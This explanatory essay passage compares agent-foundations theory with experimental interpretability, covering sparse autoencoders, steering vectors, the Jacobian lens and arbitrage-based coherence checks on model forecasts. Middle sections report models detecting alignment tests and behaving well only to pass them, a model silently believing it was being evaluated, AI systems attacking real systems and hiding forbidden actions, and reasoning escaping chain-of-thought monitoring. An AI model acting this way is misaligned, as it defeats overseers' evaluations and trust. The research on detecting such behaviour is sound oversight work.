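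The weak claim is almost certainly true, but it doesn't favour agent foundations in particular. This hypothesis came from the physics of gases, and others could come from linguistics or familiar computer algorithms. Supporters of the theory of embedded agents need successful examples from that theory.

Neither Wentworth nor Benson-Tilsen quite makes the strong claim that interpretability cannot succeed without theory. Wentworth admits that competitive markets got factories to make good nails long before anyone had a rigorous theory of markets. He also mentions the one-time pad, an encryption method that people could see was secure before anyone proved it. Researchers might find a successful alignment technique by accident in the same way, but he worries that they could also fail by accident and not know until it was too late.

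The one-time pad shows why. The sender adds a random number to each letter of the message and never uses those numbers again. With A as 0, H is 7, and adding a key of 5 gives 12. If the sender reuses that key for C, which is 2, the result is 7. An eavesdropper who doesn't know the key can subtract 7 from 12 to get 5, the difference between H and C. Someone who knows only that random numbers hide messages may think reusing them is harmless. A proof that the pad is secure would have to rely on the rule against reuse, so it would show that the rule is essential.

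This supports the moderately strong claim that without theory, people can't tell how far to trust an interpretability method. Researchers can build some trust through experiments, such as hiding a known goal in a network and checking whether the method finds it. But a method that finds every planted goal could still miss one that the network stores differently. A theory that covered every way a network could store a goal would close this gap, but nobody has one yet. Wentworth's stated plan is to resolve enough confusion about agency and abstraction to make interpretability reliable, then find a good goal among an AI system's own concepts and redirect the system towards it. He calls natural latents, his main result so far, only a foothold, and says the question of how networks represent the structure of the world is wide open.

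### The objection from the history of science

In *We have in fact reverse engineered alien datastructures*, Dmitry Vaintrob objects to the koan because scientists have often measured things successfully before they could define them. He treats physics as the alien computer, which people have understood mainly by gathering data and repairing imperfect ideas. After Max Planck introduced quanta of energy in 1900, physicists spent 25 years assembling rules about which atomic orbits were allowed. Everyone admitted that the rules made no sense, but they more or less worked. Werner Heisenberg then arranged numbers from this theory into a matrix and found a much better explanation, though Vaintrob calls his own account of that step somewhat cartoonish. He thinks physicists could have reached the same theory by starting from either waves or particles. He also thinks interpretability is in some ways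 already past the equivalent of the old quantum theory.

Commenters suggested physics might be unusually easy. One pointed out that physicists have almost unlimited data and can readily check their theories. A reply argued that researchers who study neural networks have even more of both advantages, though what they want to understand is messier. The point about advantages seems right, because these researchers can record every activation and rerun the same input as often as they like. Another commenter thought physics is easier because understanding the parts of a physical system usually helps people understand the whole, whereas they understand single neurons fairly well but not groups of neurons.

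Benson-Tilsen had already conceded in the koan that studying the data would work "in the very long run". He compares this approach to studying football so precisely that you eventually have to discover quantum mechanics. In another example, general relativity explains an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but studying Mercury would have been a poor way to arrive at the theory. He thinks Michael Faraday could learn about electromagnetism by experiment because magnets and currents show its laws fairly directly, while computer memory scrambles the ideas behind a program.

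His disagreement with Vaintrob is therefore mostly about speed, and the history of agent foundations doesn't suggest that theory is faster. MIRI gave up on its own programme partly because progress was too slow. A commenter on *The Plan* was concerned that Wentworth moves straight from a few examples to a general theory of abstraction. The commenter would first study many particular concepts in detail, and also thought the theory failed to distinguish an individual object, such as one tree, from a category, such as trees.

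Theorists may also choose the wrong ideal. Wentworth expects to need something like singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to how its error varies across all possible settings of its weights. Another commenter objected that the basic theory describes a learner that considers every setting, whereas real training moves in small steps from one setting to the next. If a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until all are in place, training would need about $e^{1000c}$ steps to find it by the commenter's rough estimate, where *c* is a constant. If the parts were useful in chunks of at most 50, it would need only about $e^{50c}$. The commenter hadn't tested this or worked it out properly, but if it is right, a theory that ignores how training proceeds could lead researchers to look for structures that no real network would learn.

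### Who is doing this work in 2026

The field is still small. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that between one and ten full-time researchers work on that topic, including Wentworth, David Lorell and Sam Eisenstat. The largest new employer of theorists is Resolution, a nonprofit. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that it had launched under the name Sequent. It changed its name two weeks after launching because a formal verification company was already called Sequent, according to *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*. Irving, who was chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, founded Resolution with colleagues from there and from Timaeus, a research group that applies singular learning theory to alignment. $52 million of Resolution's grant depends on hiring and computing needs, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

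Resolution wants principled reasons to expect that an AI system which behaves well in training and testing will also behave well in situations nobody can control. It plans to combine theory with experiments on topics including learning theory, ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and game theory, under which it lists agent foundations. It hopes to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions about training and then bring real training closer to those assumptions. It doesn't aim for a complete theory of deep learning, or for safety proofs that apply to neural networks.

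Resolution also plans to automate much of its research and expects theory to help filter out false progress. It acknowledges that current AI models are worse than the best human researchers at judging which theorems to prove, and suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. If so, automation may help least with the conceptual work that Wentworth and Benson-Tilsen consider essential.

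Resolution's agent foundations team consists of Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen lists three current projects, on concepts, trust and legitimacy, and the foundations of game theory. The concepts project builds on condensation, Eisenstat's theory of concepts, and is the closest of the three to interpretability. Gillen argues that most engineers can reason precisely about situations they haven't yet seen, but that AI developers can't. He also thinks the team's work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that delaying superintelligence is generally a higher priority than technical safety research.

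## The case for experiment before ideal theory

Others had doubted long before Gillen that agent foundations would be ready in time. Some also thought its researchers were wrong to start with ideal reasoners instead of real ones. Interpretability researchers have since argued about whether to aim for a complete explanation of a network or for results they can use now. They were mostly judging their own field's methods, so their conclusions are not judgments of logical induction or embedded agency.

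### Momentum, fitness and intelligence

In 2018 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, traced his scepticism about agent foundations to his disagreement with a mindset he called "realism about rationality". He explained it by comparing momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in a short equation, as mass times velocity, and prove things about it. Little in biology makes sense without fitness, yet nobody can write a simple formula for it in terms of an organism's more basic traits. Thick fur helps in the Arctic but is a burden in a desert, so the formula would have to describe the whole organism and its surroundings.

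A realist about rationality, in Ngo's sense, expects intelligence to be more like momentum. Such a person finds it natural that a simple and powerful theory describes intelligence in general, that there is an ideal decision theory, and that any body of evidence supports one correct degree of confidence, even for a reasoner with limited computing power. Ngo was less inclined to believe these ideas, though he didn't claim they were false. Logical induction doesn't support the last idea, because two logical inductors can give the same sentence different probabilities on the same day.

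A conversation about ethics prompted Ngo's essay. He had said that people could accept some contradictions in their moral preferences, since evolution had given them a jumble of intuitions. A friend replied that this was like having an intuition that 51 (3 × 17) is prime and adopting it as an axiom. The friend thought that if someone scaled up Ngo's brain by orders of magnitude, the contradiction would break his thinking. Ngo thought a much smarter agent might still be oddly modular, as humans are, and that there might be no single correct way to scale him up.

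His main evidence was that intelligence is messy in humans, animals and neural networks, which are the closest replica of it anyone has. He acknowledged that human intelligence copes with many subjects it didn't evolve for, which suggests something more general underneath. But an animal can also thrive in a new environment, and that doesn't make its fitness easy to formalise.

Demski didn't recognise his view in this description. He thought rationality was probably closer to fitness than to momentum, but that the difference mattered little. Biologists treat fitness as an important subject without worrying much about how exact the concept is. He compared MIRI's researchers to people who notice similarities between animals and want a theory of evolution to explain them, and their critics to people who say biologists can manage without one.

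This is a good answer to anyone who thinks only exact theories are worth having, but it supports some arguments for agent foundations better than others. The theory of evolution cleared up much confusion, but nobody could have built an animal from it. If a theory of agency is similar, it could help people think about AI systems without being precise enough to build one from.

### What the limit of perfect rationality can show

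Ngo later accepted that his essay had conflated two things, and restated his objection. People can learn how something functions without knowing its nature. An engineer can work out that 12 volts across 6 ohms drives a current of 2 amps without having heard of electrons. Knowing that a current is a flow of electrons then helps with cases that the circuit rules don't explain. Ngo had assumed that MIRI was studying how intelligence functions, but Demski's reply persuaded him that it was studying the nature of intelligence.

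Ngo now objected to the method of asking mathematically what happens as intelligence increases without limit. Albert Einstein had learned a lot from thought experiments about the limit of increasing speed, but Ngo doubted that anyone would have discovered evolution by imagining organisms that lived forever or had unlimited offspring. He allowed that Thomas Malthus might have done something similar when he studied how populations grow in the long run. Even with evolutionary theory, though, Ngo did not think "perfect fitness" meant anything, and he suspected the same of perfect rationality. By 2020 he thought the core disagreement was about how much people can learn from this limiting case about the AI systems they are worried about.

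Demski partly agreed. He too had doubts about the limit, and thought agent foundations might have overemphasised it. But he strongly disagreed with classing logical induction as a study of perfect reasoners, since its whole purpose is to deal with limited computing power. It treats rationality as a way of improving, unlike older theories, which treat it as an ideal to approach. He conceded that reflective oracles still need infinite computing power and that logical induction needs a massive amount. He attributed this to the field's habit of starting with idealised rationality and trying to "drag it down to Earth".

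Ngo replied that this approach wouldn't get far if the starting point was incoherent, and that if AIXI wasn't useful to study, the cut-down version probably wasn't either. Demski defended the starting point by pointing out that calculating expected values helps people with real gambles and that statisticians depend on probability theory. He was less keen on the cut-down AIXI, which seemed to him an attempt to force something uncomputable into a computable form. He thought logical induction had been more fruitful, because making the theory computable meant solving new problems.

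Logical induction shows that agent foundations isn't only about perfect reasoners. But its criterion has no deadline, so it replaces the ideal of unlimited intelligence with one of unlimited time. Engineers train a network for a finite number of steps and then use it. Ngo's question therefore also applies to logical inductors, in a different form.

Ngo has since moved into agent foundations. By December 2025 he was working on a theory of "coalitional agency", which treats an agent as a coalition of smaller ones. This fits his 2018 remark that a much smarter agent might still be oddly modular. He now argues that a fundamental science of intelligence is possible and that too few people are attempting one. This position doesn't require perfect rationality to be a meaningful idea.

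### Three conditions for the theory to matter

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, described three conditions that must hold for MIRI's work to reduce the risk from AI. People must be able to learn more about the rationality of ideal agents, or perhaps of arbitrary ones. That knowledge must let them build AI systems they understand better than today's. The knowledge must also come in time to affect real systems, either because the problems are unusually easy or because advanced AI is a long way off. Shah thought that MIRI, and Demski in particular, seemed unusually confident of all three.

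This position is demanding because all three conditions must hold. If the first has an 80% chance of holding, and each of the others has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is only about 51%. Shah thought the best argument for MIRI's confidence was realism about rationality, because if intelligence has a simple theory, finding it could make AI systems both safer and more capable. Less optimistically, he suggested that MIRI might consider the present way of building AI so hopeless that even an unlikely alternative was the best option left.

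Theorists have made much progress towards meeting the first condition. Garrabrant and colleagues, for example, proved new results about reasoning with limited time. We don't yet know whether the second can be met, because nobody has built an advanced system from the theory. The third has caused the field the most trouble and was a large part of why MIRI gave up this research.

### Dewey's estimate for Open Philanthropy

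Daniel Dewey had quantified similar doubts in 2017. He led work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, a large funder that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving and now supports Resolution. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed arguments for highly reliable agent design, but found most of the results unpersuasive and fell back on a simple argument. The argument was that advanced AI will have a huge impact, and at some point people may no longer be able to intervene. Designers without a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason will make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic.

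Dewey agreed that AIXI and standard decision theory were unsatisfactory, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI system if nothing gave them confidence in what it was doing. But he doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would provide that confidence. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. AIXI came closest. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him it inspired them, but he considered that a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI hoped for.

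He also thought a theory could fit a network without being useful. A network that predicts its next input might in principle be described as an approximation of Solomonoff's ideal predictor. But if the network's workings have little to do with weighting programs by length, the description won't help anyone understand how it works or how it might fail. The approximation might also lose the properties that made the ideal attractive.

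Dewey tentatively put the chance that the theory would apply to early advanced AI at about 25%. If the theory matured while researchers did little other work on alignment, he gave it about a 20% chance of significantly helping them build aligned systems. He lowered this to around 10% to account for other alignment work, and thought the lower figure should guide funding. He preferred training AI systems to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or win human approval, an approach that drew on the ideas of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He gave about a 75% chance that this kind of research was more promising than MIRI's.

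Dewey's case rested partly on other people's opinions. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of MIRI's papers. Their reviews and the views of its technical advisers left Open Philanthropy with a tentative but mostly unfavourable impression. Dewey saw a problem with this evidence, because he believed MIRI's decision theory was a very significant advance in philosophy even though it had won few supporters among professional philosophers. He attributed this to social dynamics and poor communication, and considered whether the same might explain the reaction of AI researchers. He decided it probably didn't, because the reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately.

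Dewey understood Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky to think that a catastrophe was very likely without significant progress on many of MIRI's problems, though they left some room for approaches nobody had thought of. If they were right that other approaches would probably fail, MIRI's work would be worth pursuing even with a 10% chance of success. Dewey suspected that he disagreed with them less about the theory than about whether anything else could work.

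Much of Dewey's remaining hope for the theory came from the possibility that advanced AI wouldn't look like the machine learning of 2017. The most capable systems are still trained neural networks, so anyone who shared his reasoning then should probably give a lower estimate now. The estimate could rise again if someone found an example, which Dewey could not, of a theory of ideal reasoning explaining or fixing something in a working system.

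### Google DeepMind turns away from complete explanations

Interpretability researchers have also begun to demand practical examples of their own methods. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out a network's algorithms from its weights and activations, and its most ambitious goal is to reverse-engineer the entire network. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped pursuing that goal because it was disappointed by the progress that it and others had made.

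The disappointment had a lot to do with one tool, the sparse autoencoder. Researchers had found that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept by a combination of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this packing. It learns a long list of directions $d_i$ and describes each set of activations *x* as a sum of a few of them, in amounts $f_i$ that are zero or more. A common version minimises

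$$\Big\|x-\sum_i f_i d_i\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

where the first part measures the error and the second penalises the use of many directions. Suppose that two neurons have activations (3, 4), and the list contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could use 3 of the first and 4 of the second, at a penalty of 7λ. It could also use 5 of the third, which gives the same activations at a penalty of only 5λ, so it prefers that. If the third direction turns out to be active whenever the text mentions cats, the researcher has found a "cat" feature that neither neuron represents alone.

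The method worked well at first on very small networks. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a layman's history, describes a feature for "God" in a toy network of 512 neurons. On real language models, different teams got different maps of the same network. Features also turned out to be vaguer than their labels. For example, one labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text.

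Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mostly trying to reduce the reconstruction error for a given number of active directions. In hindsight the team considers this a significant mistake, because nobody knew what a smaller error meant. If the autoencoder reproduces (3, 4) as (3, 3.9), the missing 0.1 could be noise or something important. The team learned more from trying to use the autoencoders. It had predicted that a classifier built on a few interpretable features would cope better with unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but the prediction was mostly wrong. Sparse autoencoders were useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that distinguish entities a model knows facts about from those it doesn't.

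The team now starts from a practical problem with future AI systems and picks a "proxy task", a test on today's models that should track progress on that problem. It tries simple methods first and develops complicated ones only if the simple ones fail. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but they aim to stop after about two weeks and look for a task that would confirm what they think they have learned.

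The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, shortly before release. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers took a pair of contrasting prompts and used the difference in the model's activations to obtain a direction *v* associated with being tested. They then subtracted some multiple α of it while the model ran:

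$$h'=h-\alpha v$$

With these changes to its activations, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. This vector, from a single pair of prompts, worked better than anything the researchers got from sparse autoencoders. Their very incomplete understanding of the model's internals was enough to show that the tests had been misleading. The hard part was checking that the misbehaviour came from removing the model's awareness of being tested, and not from a side effect of disturbing the activations.

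Google DeepMind acknowledges that proxy tasks are subject to Goodhart's law. A lie detector that flags a lie only when a model explicitly writes that it should lie might score perfectly on a benchmark and miss real deception. The team responds by continually asking how success on the task could differ from success at the real goal. The same difficulty led Wentworth to ask for mathematical definitions, but researchers can at least get an answer from a proxy task now.

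A proxy task can also test understanding directly. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who hadn't been told the goal tried to uncover it. The DeepMind team still calls ambitious reverse engineering one bet among several, but wants people to judge it by what it achieves on tasks.

### Anthropic shortens its horizon

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. It had mainly pursued the long-term goal of fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team has also begun describing how models think at different levels of abstraction, so it hasn't abandoned basic science.

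One reason is that models are becoming harder to monitor by reading what they write. Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and overseers can check it for signs of trouble. But Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of the reasoning happens only in the activations, people will have to look for it there.

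Incidents also add pressure to experiment now. AI systems, including Claude, have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Because these systems are already deployed, investigators can't wait for a theory of agency to find out what the model was "thinking" at the time and what in its situation led it to act.

One of the tools for this work translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the language model they wanted to study, one to turn activations into a written description and the other to recover the activations from that description alone. Better recovery raised the score for both. The training did not reward descriptions for being true or readable, but on Claude Haiku 3.5,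 Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 they grew more informative during training.

Anthropic used the tool in its audit of Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put it, the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't mention this. They checked these findings with other methods. A critical forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that nobody can trace which part of the activations produced a given description, and that the model writing the descriptions may make things up. The objection is fair, and it is why the findings needed independent checks. The audit also relies on an everyday notion of belief, the kind theorists consider too vague, but that notion was good enough to show Anthropic that the model might be recognizing its tests.

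### What Anthropic's Jacobian lens showed

Anthropic's work on the Jacobian lens is a good example of what researchers can find by experiment. The lens reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Suppose someone asks a model how many legs a web-spinning animal has. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, "eight". If the lens displayed "spider" halfway through the calculation, it would recover a step in the reasoning without anyone having to train a probe for spiders first.

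The lens takes its name from the Jacobian, a table of rates of change. Each entry records how much one output of a calculation would change if someone slightly increased one of its inputs. Here the inputs are the activations $h_\ell$ at layer ℓ, and the outputs *y* are later quantities that influence what the model writes. The rates vary from one piece of text to another, so researchers calculate them at a large number *N* of positions and take the average:

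$$J_\ell=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial h_{\ell,i}}$$

To read a new set of activations, researchers multiply it by this table and see which words the result makes most likely. The lens is based on how activations affect later ones. But it describes the average effect of small changes across many texts, so it could mislead in an unusual case.

Noise can also distort the average. Suppose increasing an activation raises the score for "spider" by 2.0 per unit at one position and 2.2 at another, but at a third the calculation is very noisy and gives −7. The average is about −0.9, so the lens would treat the activation as evidence against "spider". Without the noisy position, the average would be 2.1. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version called the J++ lens. They sort the activations at each layer into clusters, calculate a separate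 table for each cluster, and combine the tables using learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings.

In its developers' tests, the J++ lens found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens. They ask readers to treat this result like a colleague's preliminary findings at a lab meeting. The improvement is typical of experimental work, because they could see that some readings were bad and change the method until there were fewer. To do this, they needed cases in which they could recognise a good reading, but not a theory of what a concept is.

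Anthropic introduced the original lens in July 2026 in a paper about Claude, its deployed model. According to Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the main finding is that Claude has a small, privileged set of representations it can report on, control and reason with, on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. The paper calls this set a "global workspace", a term from Bernard Baars's psychological theory that a small amount of information becomes available to the whole mind while most processing stays in the background. The researchers therefore relied partly on theory to understand their result, but it was a theory of human minds, not of ideal agents.

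An agent like AIXI, with time to compute everything, would not need to reserve a few representations for deliberate reasoning. The finding that Claude does so supports Ngo's suspicion that treating agents as perfectly rational can hide important features of real systems. But Claude and the human mind may have arrived at a similar arrangement for similar reasons, and a theory of reasoning with limited resources might explain why. In Demski's comparison, resemblances of this kind made biologists need a theory of evolution.

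The result also limits what overseers can learn from the lens. If the lens mainly detects what a model could put into words, it might miss an aim that operates through automatic processing. Experiments could show whether this happens, but researchers would need some idea of what such an aim would look like.

### The defence of more ambitious work

Ngo was among those who objected to the DeepMind team's reasoning. The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and especially values results that would matter if general AI arrives in two to five years. Ngo argued that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that people can rarely predict how they will be useful. Isaac Newton couldn't have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he invented it. Ngo worried that a generation of safety researchers was settling for small reductions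 in risk without knowing that anything more was possible, though he thought this was less true of the DeepMind team than of others.

A commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps, and that not everyone believes survival requires understanding intelligence from first principles. Another pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that now worries people. Google DeepMind argues that even if general AI is 20 years away, research with frequent feedback moves faster than research without it. The history of agent foundations gives this some support, since its theorists could work for years without learning whether their approach was right. But feedback helps only if it measures the right thing, and Ngo argues that nobody could have designed the right test for mechanics before Newton.

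Others think that complete understanding was never as far off as it seemed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the last layer of InceptionV1, the model that early researchers studied most, almost no neurons made sense. Cammarata attributes this to weak tools and flaws in the network's design. He reports that with ordinary improvements to the design, and no change in the network's size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

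He reports something similar for language models. In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of the neuron responses had one main function. If this is right, researchers can study a network's neurons directly, without training a second network to untangle them. The essay is an informal working hypothesis from a company with an interest in the subject. Some people at OpenAI called it historic, while Leo Gao, who has defended ambitious interpretability, was reportedly among the specialists who called it "fine". Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers it solid work that people have oversold, and cautions against comparing the 90% with a much lower figure from earlier research as if both measured the same thing.

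Even if researchers knew what most neurons in a network respond to, they would still not know what the network is aiming at. They would also have to show how the neurons combine to produce a plan or a decision, and Cammarata expects large-scale automated experiments to help with that.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, applies the DeepMind team's standard to individual neurons in openly released models. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by looking at which texts activated them and what they added to the output, partly using the Jacobian lens. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, they worked about as well as trained methods.

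Shone and Dunlap also examined the neurons of models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods seemed to have hidden the knowledge without removing it, even though the models did worse on questions about it, which is an ordinary test of whether such training has worked.

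## Whether a language model's beliefs cohere

Shone and Dunlap found that a model trained to do badly on questions about cyberattacks may still have the knowledge to answer them. Overseers would therefore like to learn what a model believes without relying on its answers being honest. A logical inductor's prices come to follow the laws of probability. If a model's beliefs did too, overseers could compare its answers to related questions and treat contradictions as a warning. They could also search its activations for a quantity that follows these laws.

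A language model may not have degrees of belief at all. *Are language models rational?* (2024), a philosophical paper, points out that a model's built-in probabilities concern the next piece of text, whereas a degree of belief concerns a whole claim. If a model gives the word "yes" a probability of 0.7, that number might be its confidence that the answer is yes, or its estimate of how many writers would say yes. Most researchers who study outputs avoid this problem by asking the model to state a probability.

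### Betting against a forecaster

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) try to judge forecasts about distant events without waiting for the outcomes. They treat a model's forecasts as prices and measure inconsistency by the largest profit an arbitrageur could guarantee by trading on them, much like the trader who sells a sentence and its negation when they cost too much. The arbitrageur bets by changing prices. If she moves the price of a claim from *p* to *q*, she receives log *q* − log *p* dollars if the claim turns out true and log(1 − *q*) − log(1 − *p*) dollars if it turns out false.

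Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 that a candidate will win an election and 0.6 that she won't. The arbitrageur does best by moving these prices to about 0.449 and 0.551, which add up to 1. If the candidate wins, the arbitrageur loses 10.6 cents on the first claim and gains 11.7 cents on the second. If the candidate loses, the arbitrageur gains 9.6 cents and loses 8.6 cents. She makes about one cent either way. For forecasts *F*(*x*) and *F*(¬*x*), the guaranteed profit is

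$$-2\log\left(\sqrt{F(x)\,(1-F(\neg x))}+\sqrt{(1-F(x))\,F(\neg x)}\right)$$

Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they guarantee a profit of about 5.7 cents. The measure gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1, where a small change in probability is a large change in the odds.

Paleka and colleagues counted a profit of one cent or more as a failure. One of their ten checks requires the same forecast for two wordings of a question, and another requires the probability of *P* times the probability of *Q* given *P* to equal the probability of both. They took questions from prediction websites and news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended, and asked each in a separate query. Most forecasters answered 5,000 sets of related questions. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini, all deployed at the time.

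On the questions from prediction websites, o1-mini failed the negation check 58% of the time and the paraphrase check 56% of the time. It broke the rule for "*P* and *Q*" less often, in 24% of cases.

More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The combined arbitrage measure had a correlation of 0.62 with the Brier score on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions. However, the models' error rates on a general knowledge test had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38, so much of the relationship may reflect that better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The check on conditional probabilities had the highest correlations, at 0.92 and 0.71. The negation check had a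 correlation of 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on the other.

If incoherence caused the errors, removing it should improve the forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini by replacing its forecasts with the arbitrageur's corrected prices. The new forecasts were more consistent on the checks used to correct them, but not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate. A forecaster needs no skill to pass some consistency checks, since always answering 50% would satisfy the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly.

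### Results from current models

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, searched for the best combination of bets against 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked the models about the next day's return on a stock, measured in standard deviations. In one very incoherent case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two add to 0.7833. A trader who buys a third of a share in each of the narrower ranges and sells a third of a share in the wider one makes about 1.1 cents, whatever the stock does.

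The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models were much closer in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. The more coherent models again tended to be more accurate.

Andrews and Sarkar tested GPT-OSS-120B in more detail. Its forecasts became less coherent when the user mentioned that their phone battery was at 70%, and much less coherent when the user said their gut feeling was 70%. When the researchers asked about all 14 events in one query, the incoherence almost disappeared. Random variation doesn't seem to explain the incoherence, because 95% of answers were identical across five repetitions. The model can evidently produce coherent forecasts when related questions appear together, but its answers to separate queries don't seem to come from one stable set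 of beliefs.

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, suggests why training on text might cause this. Imagine a body of text by two equally productive authors, one who always asserts a claim and one who always denies it. If 60% of the first author's writing is formal and 60% of the second's is informal, a perfect predictor of this text gives the claim a probability of 0.6 in a formal context and 0.4 in an informal one. Someone who asks the question in both styles can sell a bet on the claim at 60 cents and buy it at 40, for a sure profit of 20 cents. Both probabilities are correct predictions of the text, so more training data would not remove the difference. But a user's choice of style is not evidence of whether the claim is true.

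The best current models do well on at least one demanding check. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested the law of total probability on seven deployed models. In one of his problems, a newspaper reports on whether a textile plant will close, and its record suggests a probability of 0.258 that it is careful and 0.742 that it is careless. The chance of closure is 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall chance must be

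$$0.258\times0.114+0.742\times0.374\approx0.307$$

Potash asked for each of these probabilities separately and compared the model's direct answer with the one its other answers implied. The two differed by 1.5 percentage points on average for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest average difference, equivalent to about 9 points for probabilities near 50%. Within every model, larger differences went with larger errors. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because two different answers can't both be right. But the difference doesn't show which answer to trust, and the implied answer was closer to the truth in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model.

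A language model can obey one law of probability and still violate another. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 never gave "*A* and *B*" a higher probability than *A*, but in about 29% of another set of comparisons, its probabilities moved the wrong way as a quantity increased.

These results don't settle whether language models resemble logical inductors. A logical inductor can be incoherent on any given day but improves as its market runs, whereas a deployed model's weights stay fixed until its developers update them. The nearest equivalent to extra days in the market may be extra reasoning before an answer. Potash tested whether longer reasoning improves coherence by asking the same questions in three wordings. The wordings that led to longer reasoning made the answers neither more nor less coherent.

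### Contrast-consistent search

The probabilities a model states may not reflect what it internally represents as true, particularly if it has learned to repeat common mistakes or please its users. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find this information in a model's activations using a probe trained without correct answers. They reasoned that few features other than truth would obey the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to one.

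Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers record the model's activations for each and subtract the average for all the "yes" statements or all the "no" statements, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then converts the activations into two numbers between 0 and 1, *p*⁺ for the "yes" statement and *p*⁻ for the "no" statement. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average over all questions of

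$$\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. The second term prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 1 but give a loss of 0.25, while 0.99 and 0.01 give only 0.0001.

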